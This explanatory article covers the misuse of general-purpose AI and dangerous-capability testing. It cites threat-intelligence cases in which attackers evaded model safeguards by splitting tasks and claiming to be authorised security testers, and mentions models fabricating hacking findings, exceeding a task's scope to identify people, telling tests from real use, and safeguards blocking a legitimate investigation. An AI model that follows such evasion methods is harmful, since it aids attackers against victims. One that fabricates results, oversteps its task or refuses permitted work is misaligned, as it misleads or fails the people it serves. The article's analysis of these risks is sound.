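# Misuse of general-purpose AI by malicious users, and why models are tested for dangerous capabilities

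## What misuse and capability evaluation mean

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write software, analyse data and explain science for almost anyone who opens an account. Some users want to do harm. Misuse is the harm a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Companies, governments and outside researchers try to anticipate it with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, including on tasks it would normally refuse.

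In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an example of each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a threat intelligence report, a published account of malicious activity that a company or agency has detected and investigated. One case is a weapons cell in northern Yemen, in territory that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI, Anthropic Says* (2026). The cell used Claude, Anthropic's model, in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but the company saw only part of the programme.

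Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested whether models could write code that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. The best performer, Claude Opus 5, wrote code that hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches. No model's code could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged or dodging.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

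A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, contrasts it with narrow AI, which serves one function. This generality makes misuse hard to prevent by design. For example, Anthropic's rules forbid weapons work, but a model that is good at control software in general will be fairly good at control software for a rocket.

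A threat actor is a person or group that attempts such harm, from a lone fraudster to a state agency. Anthropic's report covers spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions as well as ordinary criminals.

Whether a use counts as harmful can depend on whose point of view is taken. The rocket builders in Yemen, for example, presumably thought their cause was good. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the first broad survey of the subject, takes the victim's point of view, which settles most cases but not all. Anthropic lists among its cases of biological misuse a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom molecules. The declared goal was new painkillers, but the same atlas could help someone design paralysing toxins. Anthropic banned the account for getting around its regional restrictions, and says it does not assert that the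 scientists in these cases meant harm. A "misuse case" in a company's report can therefore be a confirmed crime, a breach of the terms of service or a well-founded worry.

Misuse differs from an accident in that someone intends the harm. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose, the harm is accidental. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, calls such cases mistakes and says that ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, should greatly reduce them because there is no adversary. People who misuse a model are adversaries, and they adapt. The Yemen cell, for example, hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the project.

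In misalignment, the model itself pursues a harmful aim that nobody asked for, because training has left it with goals or habits that its makers did not intend. Not every catalogue divides the risks this way. Bengio and colleagues put both unreliable answers and loss of control over AI systems under "malfunctions", and malicious use under a separate heading.

Whether a well-aligned model is also safe from misuse depends on whom it is aligned with. Alignment can refer to the intentions of the developer, the user or society at large, and a model that faithfully serves its user will also serve one who is a criminal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse of future systems with general human-like intelligence. They also argue that some approaches to alignment would, in principle,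 leave that risk unchanged.

Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment. In another of Anthropic's September tests, models had to work out where the anonymous writers of old Twitter posts lived. Models regularly tried to identify the writers too, although the task only required a location. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post for somebody's grandmother and searched genealogy records for it. The user was a researcher, so no misuse took place. If the user had been a stalker, the harmful aim would have come from the stalker and the intrusive method from the model. By the definition above, that would be misuse because a person set the goal, but it would be a mistake to ignore the model's part. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) allows for such mixtures.

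### Dual use

Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Before a release, the engineer who maintains a program might type, "Find the security flaws in this program and tell me which ones an outsider could exploit." An intruder with a copy of the code might type the same words, and a good answer would help both of them.

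Brundage and colleagues considered this example and also noted that a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. They concluded that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, and that researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that someone could use to cause harm.

Context, such as who the user is and what else they have asked, sometimes reveals their purpose. But Anthropic points out that capable threat actors know AI companies are watching and keep each request plausible. Openly stated malice is therefore, if anything, a sign of an amateur. The person asking may not know the purpose themselves. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

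### Capability, propensity and what a user can obtain

Three questions about a model are easy to confuse. The first is about capability, or what the model can do when someone tries hard to get its best work. The second is about propensity, or what the model tends to do. The third is about safeguards, or what a user can get out of the model despite measures that hinder misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and restricted access.

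The answers can differ for the same model. For Claude Opus 5 and drone guidance, the answer on capability is a qualified yes, given the 80% result against a parked car. That result doesn't measure propensity, because the testers told the model to write the code, and a model could be excellent at this without ever steering towards it unasked. As a safeguard, Anthropic has added classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block weapons-related requests, so a customer who asks outright for strike-drone software may well get nothing, even though this model scored best on the test.

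A malicious user may get some help from a model with safeguards after enough attempts. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemen cell's requests but let others through, and the company expects its new classifiers to be imperfect too, since the underlying engineering is dual-use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier instalment of the international review, found that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Safeguards therefore work only to a degree, which depends on the user's skill and patience as much as on the model.

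The categories overlap at one point, because a trained refusal is both a safeguard and something the model tends to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes a model's resistance to malicious users in what a propensity test should examine.

Confusing the questions leads to wrong conclusions in both directions. If a model refuses to answer a dangerous question in a test, the tester still does not know whether it could have answered, and someone who later gets around the refusal will have access to whatever the model knows. Conversely, a high score in a laboratory with the filters off does not show that members of the public can obtain the same help. Capabilities also change quickly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude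 models* (2026) that a year earlier the models were worse at improving drone or missile software.

### The vocabulary of testing

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available to them. Suppose 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 out of 100 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 10 percentage points, even though all 30 had the model's help. Anthropic uses the word more loosely in its case reports, for the extra speed, scale and depth an attacker gains over working without AI. Uplift also depends on the baseline, so if the attacker could have used a rival model instead, the uplift from this one may be small. The drone tests did not measure uplift directly, because no group of people attempted the same tasks with and without a model.

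A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause which harm, by what steps, and which step the AI would make easier. In a rough threat model for the Yemen cell, the actors already have rocket hardware and know how to handle it. They want a weapon that steers itself, which takes airframes, motors, explosives, guidance software and repeated field tests. Software is the step where the AI can do the work of people they lack. A test based on this threat model would therefore cover guidance code but not metalworking. It would not show whether software was what held the cell back, and a failed rocket test does not show that either.

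Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. When elicitation is poor, a capable model can score low and testers can wrongly conclude that it is weak. In the drone-strike test, each model had twelve launches per trial and received flight logs and camera frames after each one so that it could correct its code. It had no internet access or human partner, so Anthropic describes the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". A newer obstacle is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

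A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it carry out many steps in a row. It can change the outcome a good deal, so a score measures the model and its scaffold together. The Yemen cell worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first one's work.

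An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Its developer cannot monitor how downloaded copies are used or withdraw them. Account bans and company-side filters, which provide much of the protection against misuse of a model like Claude, do not work on these copies. Open-weight models are behind the leading models, by less than a year according to a late-2025 estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 15% on the parked-car test.

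That lag is one source of lead time, which in this field means the interval between a test that first shows a capability and the capability's wide availability to malicious users. Developers can use this time to prepare. Some do so by setting a capability threshold in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger precautions.

### From the 2018 report to the 2023 proposal

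Worry about the malicious use of AI predates chatbots. In February 2017, a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report by Brundage and colleagues came out a year later and had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, companies and campaign groups. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. The report defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years.

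The report's main argument rests on a few general properties of AI systems. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply or quickly than a person, and it can do the task many more times if given more computing power or copied. The software spreads easily and may exceed human ability. It also lets an attacker stay anonymous and at a distance from the victim.

The paper concluded from this that three changes would follow if defences did not keep up. The first was that existing threats would grow. Its main example was spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one victim. A convincing message takes skilled labour, because somebody has to choose the target, study their contacts and write in a plausible voice. Attackers therefore have to choose between sending a few good messages and many crude ones. If the research and writing are automated, they largely no longer face that choice.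 More people can carry out attacks, existing attackers can attack more often, and both can target victims who previously weren't worth the effort. The attacker might not need to speak the victim's language.

Second, new threats would appear, such as imitating a real person's voice or exploiting weaknesses in AI systems themselves, for example by altering a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Third, the typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

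The report illustrates these points with invented scenarios. In one, a cleaning robot slips in among a ministry's own machines, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The report says some of the attacks it describes were already happening in limited form, but it is mainly a forecast, and it leaves open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run. The systems it considers mostly did one kind of task each, such as classifying images, playing Go or synthesising speech. No product on the market could yet help the same customer with both phishing letters and rocket software.

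*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and let it influence what they study. The field should borrow good practice from areas with longer experience of the problem, above all computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion. None of these recommendations asked developers to routinely check every new system for dangerous abilities. Shevlane and colleagues proposed this in 2023, for general-purpose models and for harm on an extreme scale. Five of their 21 authors had also co-written the 2018 report.

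## The argument for testing what models can do

Shevlane and colleagues called a risk extreme if it could cost tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or disrupt the social and political order as badly as a war between states would. They did not write out their case for testing as a formal argument, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Training a general-purpose model tends to produce harmful abilities along with useful ones, even when the developer isn't looking for them.
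2. Developers cannot reliably predict from the training process which abilities a model will have.
3. Some people with access to a capable model will want to do harm, so it is not enough that the model behaves well by itself.
4. Some harms are permanent, and so is the release of a model's weights.
5. Testing can reveal a dangerous ability before the model becomes widely available.

Developers should therefore test for dangerous abilities during training and before release, and use the results when deciding how to train, secure and release the model.

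The first four premises each rule out an easier alternative to testing. If training produced only the abilities a developer wanted, the developer could leave out the harmful ones. If abilities were predictable, the developer could forecast them instead. If all users meant well, only the model's own behaviour would matter. If mistakes were reversible, the developer could release the model, watch what happened and correct them.

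### The ingredients of extreme risk

Shevlane and colleagues list nine abilities that could contribute to extreme harm. Some are plainly offensive, such as breaking into computer systems, acquiring weapons and manipulating people. Others, such as long-term planning, would make many kinds of plot more effective. Another is "self-proliferation", a model's ability to escape from the computers it runs on, earn money and operate copies of itself or other AI systems. The list excludes general skills such as browsing the web, although most plots would need them.

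The worst cases combine several of these abilities. Shevlane's diagram of the "ingredients for extreme risk" shows that some can come from the user, hired workers or other AI systems rather than the model. A model that can find flaws in a power company's software but cannot plan an attack could still be dangerous if its user can plan one. The last ingredient is the harmful use itself, which comes from a malicious user, a misaligned model or both.

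The paper therefore proposes a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is poorly aligned. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, so testers do not have to guess how many malicious users there will be.

The rule does not indicate how likely the harm is, and it is vague about what "sufficient" means. If a tool can count as sufficient when it supplies only one of the things a user needs to cause harm, many ordinary tools, including search engines, would qualify as highly dangerous. To avoid that result, testers have to ask what the model adds, and much of the later debate has been about how to measure this.

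### Why waiting for harm is not enough

Waiting to see whether anyone does serious harm with a model works badly when the harm is a rare event. As a hypothetical example, suppose that groups make 100 attempts a year at some catastrophic attack, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and that a new model triples that chance to 0.3%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.997^100, or about 74%, so developers would probably see no successful attack that year even though the model had made each attempt three times as likely to succeed.

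| | 0.1% chance per attempt | 0.3% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in a year | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of no success in a year | 90% | 74% |
| Chance of no success in ten years | 37% | 5% |

So the danger has tripled, but in about three years out of four there is still no attack. An observer who at first thought the two success rates equally likely would, after one quiet year, still put the probability of the higher rate at 45%. It would take around ten quiet years in a row to make the higher rate look implausible, and if that rate is the true one, the expected number of attacks over those ten years is three. If each attack killed 10,000 people, the expected death toll would have risen from 1,000 a year to 3,000.

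Fraud is different because it is so common. With a million attempts a year and the same two success rates, successful frauds would rise from about 19 a week to about 58. Investigators would notice the increase within a month or two, even if most victims never reported the crime. They would still have to work out whether AI was the cause. Observation can therefore track frequent harms such as fraud, but rare and severe harms need another source of evidence.

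*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts this point and counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside harms that have already occurred. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead regulators to systematically neglect certain risks. They add that defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) starts from an imagined attack and works backwards to trace how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

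The arithmetic does not show that any real model has caused a threefold increase. Anyone who fears such an increase still needs a reason to expect it, and a year without incidents does not provide one, even though it is weak evidence of safety.

### Can developers predict or remove dangerous abilities?

A recent case supports the premise that models can develop harmful abilities without their developers intending it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at a rate not seen before. *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (2026), an article about the announcement, describes these abilities as unintended. This is not very surprising, since programming skill has both legitimate and harmful uses.

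Some developers hope to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes research into whether this is possible. If the research succeeds, the first premise would no longer hold for models built that way. The developer would still have to test such a model, though, because there is no other obvious way to know whether the separation worked.

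Prediction is a more serious alternative to testing, but it is better used to help testers decide what to test for than to replace testing. Shevlane and colleagues themselves recommend that developers study smaller models to forecast what a larger one will be able to do. However, some abilities appear only at a larger scale, and others go unnoticed in models that already exist. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step.

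The same example also counts against testing, because anyone who had tested GPT-3 before that discovery would have underestimated it. This is one reason a test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, and they warn that too much faith in the results could lead developers to release risky models "under a false sense of security".

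### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no one can judge a model safe or unsafe by examining the model alone. They say safety depends largely on the context in which someone uses the model, and the model usually has no access to this context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A message that mentions an urgent deadline and asks an employee to open an attachment is an ordinary email. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker never has to show it to the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Likewise, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately. They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful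 however it is used.

If they are right, no test can certify that a model is safe from misuse. They say testers should not ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Shevlane and colleagues concede much of this. The first limitation they list is that risk depends on factors beyond the AI system, and they describe testing as necessary but not sufficient.

But Narayanan and Kapoor would still evaluate capabilities. In place of safety certificates, they want testers to find out what attackers can do with the best models. One of their examples is a complete cyberattack, in which a model gathers information from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, extracts data and hides the traces. Defenders would then get "early warning" and could prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor also think outsiders should lead this work. A developer has an incentive not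 to look for the strongest possible attack, because it may discover a danger it has no way to prevent.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what should follow from testing than about testing itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely.

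A correction in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives O'Keefe some support. They first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether the person pictured has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the loss to legitimate users is tolerable, whereas a ban on emails would be absurd. By that reasoning, restrictions on a model make most sense for abilities that malicious users could do great harm with and that few other people need. Some abilities in biology and cybersecurity may fit this description, though certainly not all do.

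### When skill is not the bottleneck

Many plots fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information about creating pathogens is already on the internet. The hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. A group also needs people who want to commit mass murder and can work together long enough to do it. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

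How much this matters depends on how often groups lack the necessary skill. To continue the invented example, suppose an attempt succeeds only if the group obtains the materials, holds together and has the skill, and that each condition independently has a 10% chance of being met. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds. If a model raises the chance of having the skill to 30%, the success rate triples to 0.3%, even though the other two chances stay at 10%. But if 90% of groups already had the skill, a model that taught it to all the rest would raise the success rate by only about a ninth.

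Whether the objection holds depends on which obstacles real groups face, and this will vary by type of harm. Some groups may lack only the experts, as the weapons cell in Yemen perhaps did.

A general-purpose model may also help with more than the science. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that it has some use in almost all knowledge work, which would include finding suppliers or solving problems in the laboratory. In 2024 they criticised an OpenAI study of biological threats for measuring only whether people found information more easily, when what matters is whether AI helps them get a laboratory, equipment and reagents. A broader test would address this criticism.

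The claim that models add little has also become less convincing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. A year later, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats (quoted in Toner, 2025, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*).

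In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that AI may lower some information barriers but still argue that the later steps are the best place to intervene. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

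### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the extra risk to society that a model adds beyond the risk from existing tools. It is related to uplift but also accounts for defences. For example, a model might help a criminal write many more scam emails but add little risk if spam filters catch them all.

Kapoor and colleagues say a study of misuse should do six things: identify the threat and the attacker, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state its assumptions. They examined seven studies of open-weight models, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six of them incomplete, though they noted that this did not necessarily make those studies wrong.

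They also applied the scheme to two kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. For fake intimate images of real people, they judged the risk to be considerable. Open image models could be adapted to depict a particular person, many ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. The cybersecurity assessment dates from early 2024 and is no guide to the models of 2026. They expected such assessments to change as capabilities improved.

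This objection exposes a gap in the 2023 argument. A capability evaluation can show that a model is able to explain how a pathogen spreads, but people can also find that explanation in a library. To show marginal risk, evaluators have to compare the model with existing tools. Few did so in 2024, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

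Still, the demand for evidence is reasonable only if the evidence can exist. For fake images, it came from victims and journalists. For a catastrophic attack, requiring documented cases would mean waiting for the first one. An experiment that compares people with and without access to a model would provide evidence before any attack occurred. Kapoor and colleagues do not require evidence of casualties, and they admit that their scheme does not cover "unknown unknowns", or risks nobody has thought of yet.

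Companies have since adopted the idea, which has changed the dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats heightened marginal risk as one reason to include a danger in a company's safety framework. Under its own framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes this passage, objects that Microsoft's judgement of its own risk then depends on how much risk other companies tolerate.

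The underlying problem is the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers are inconsistent about which they use. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks minor compared with the last, but ten releases multiply the total risk by 2.6. Alaga and Chen, in GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), call this gradual, unnoticed increase a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one company lowers its precautions and many others do the same at once.

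*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the moral objection more bluntly. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, a second, equally careless laboratory does not excuse the first.

Both baselines are useful, however. Comparing a new model with the world before AI shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, while comparing it with current models shows whether holding back that one release would achieve anything. Problems arise when a company uses the second comparison to describe the total danger AI has added. It could avoid this by publishing both figures.

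### Releases that nobody can undo

The developer of a closed model, one that runs only on servers the developer controls or supervises, can restrict or withdraw it. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can stop further downloads from official sites, but Kapoor and colleagues explain that existing copies remain and users can share them. They conclude that "open release of model weights is irreversible", although their paper is generally sympathetic to open models. Users can also train their copies to stop refusing requests.

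Hardly anyone disputes that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, led to talk in Washington of restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against such restrictions, had more than 270 signatories by early August, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Even this letter concedes the loss of control, and also that modified versions are hard to trace.

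Its signatories argue that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers. They could cite the case of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face wanted to investigate using leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, 2026). Withholding a model also does harm, and some of that harm is irreversible too.

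Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days after it was published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thinks these tests should be used to determine whether open models pose a greater risk. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Competitors have accused Anthropic, which sells closed models, of seeking protection, but the tests Amodei wants would apply to Anthropic's models too.

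Open release cannot be undone. This does not make it wrong, but the developer must first test the model that a determined user could make from the weights. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The altered version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. The result describes the worst that OpenAI could produce in 2025, and anyone who has the weights can keep improving the model.

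### How much time a warning buys

Even if a developer restricts a model after a test reveals a dangerous ability, other developers will probably reach the same level before long, and some will publish their models' weights. Uren, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), argues that such progress has made the debate about who should have access to Claude Mythos moot.

Toner, a policy researcher, explains why restrictions become less effective over time. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, not the best one. A permanent ban on models above a certain level would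 therefore have to cover more people and machines each year.

She proposes treating this lead time as an "adaptation buffer", which defenders could use to train power grid operators, develop medicines that work against many pathogens, or stockpile protective equipment. Testing starts the buffer earlier, and briefly delaying open release makes it end later. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controls on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

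Kapoor and Narayanan reach nearly the same conclusion. They oppose licences and bans, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. But they consider testing before release a comparatively mild intervention that, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

This makes the fifth premise more modest than it might seem. A test has to give notice early enough for somebody to act, and somebody then has to act, but the test does not have to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands forever. Toner herself thinks the time this gives could prove too short if AI advances very fast, and Kapoor and Narayanan observe that governments have so far done little to use that time.

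### The risk of advertising what models can do

Tests can also help people who want to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues worry that published results could encourage investment in new weapons, and they recall a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test questions on dangerous subjects can be used to train a dangerous model. The prompts and training methods that bring out a hidden ability in one model may work on a similar one. Deliberately training a dangerous model in order to study it could be comparable to experiments that make viruses more harmful.

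The paper proposes publishing selectively. Developers could tell each other only that a model has crossed a certain threshold, set high enough to reveal little, and withhold further details until release. They could also keep some tests private, which would stop other developers from training their models to pass them. But secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the results or preparing for what is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the cybersecurity community has long faced this choice and has generally concluded that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

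The worry that publishing test results helps malicious users is most persuasive when the results describe methods or reveal abilities that nobody yet suspects. It is weaker when they give only scores on tasks that malicious users are already attempting. For example, Anthropic's drone results show how well Kimi K3, which is free to download, does at drone guidance. A weapons builder could have found that out with a simulator and some time, while people responsible for defending against drones might not have thought to try.

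## Public reports of AI used in cyberattacks

Public knowledge of AI-assisted hacking comes mainly from AI model providers, security firms and police agencies. Each sees only part of an attack. A model provider can read what an attacker asked the model to do, while a security firm hired by the victim can examine what happened on the victim's network. The two rarely report on the same incident, so most of the cases below rely largely on one organisation's account.

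### How a threat intelligence report comes about

A provider's investigation can start with its own monitoring or with information from outside. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a long-running attack that set off the company's detection systems in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company found a large number of accounts belonging to fraudulently employed North Korean IT workers through public reporting by outsiders, and found more through private information from partners.

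Investigators then review the accounts' activity to identify the targets and what the attacker took. They ban accounts as they find them and warn victims and authorities. This took ten days for the September 2025 attack. Anthropic gives each actor a label beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", and called the actor behind this attack GTG-1002.

Working out who was behind a cyberattack often relies on circumstantial evidence. Anthropic attributed the attacks by GTG-1002 to the Chinese state. Jacob Klein of Anthropic gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Its members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and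 apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose everything, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

An AI provider has detailed evidence of its model's part in an attack because it can examine the attacker's instructions, the commands the model ran and the data that came back. It cannot see work the attacker did by hand or with another company's model, and it may not know what the attacker does after being banned.

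Stolen access makes malicious users harder to identify and block. An API key is a code that lets software use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. A thief who uses someone else's key gets free computing power, and the activity appears to come from the owner. In some cases in 2026, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. If the provider blocks the key, the thief can switch to another.

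Security firms can study the damage from an attack, but they often have to guess how much of the work a model did. Google is better placed than most because it has evidence of both. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity on Gemini, Google's model, and on investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business.

Providers also have mixed motives for publishing. A misuse report embarrasses the company whose product the attacker used, but it also advertises the product's abilities and the company's monitoring. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities behind the attack also make Claude crucial for defence. The selection of cases probably distorts public understanding of misuse more than these motives do. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than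 typical misuse, so they show what some attackers have done but can't be used to estimate how many are capable of it.

### August 2025: an extortion campaign

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

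Claude did much of the hands-on work. It searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal move through networks and decided which data to copy. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes with threats tailored to each victim. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. As background to every task, the criminal gave Claude a cover story about authorised security testing.

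The evidence for the model's role is fairly strong, since Anthropic could examine the activity directly. The evidence for the harm is weaker because Anthropic does not name the victims or report whether any paid, and it describes the 17 organisations only as "potentially" affected. The ransom notes it published are simulations. Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity.

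### November 2025: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the extortion case, a person still closely directed the work, but Anthropic claimed that the group GTG-1002 had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

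The operators chose a target and started a program that divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. People also decided which stolen data to keep.

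When used for hacking, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic estimated the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and the figure covers only the tactical work of the attacks. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the scaffold, which people did beforehand. Some of that work may not appear in Anthropic's records.

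Outside researchers questioned how much of this was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the group had used tools that defenders already knew how to detect. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. Tentler misread the figure, which is the share of the work that Claude did, not the share of requests it fulfilled correctly.

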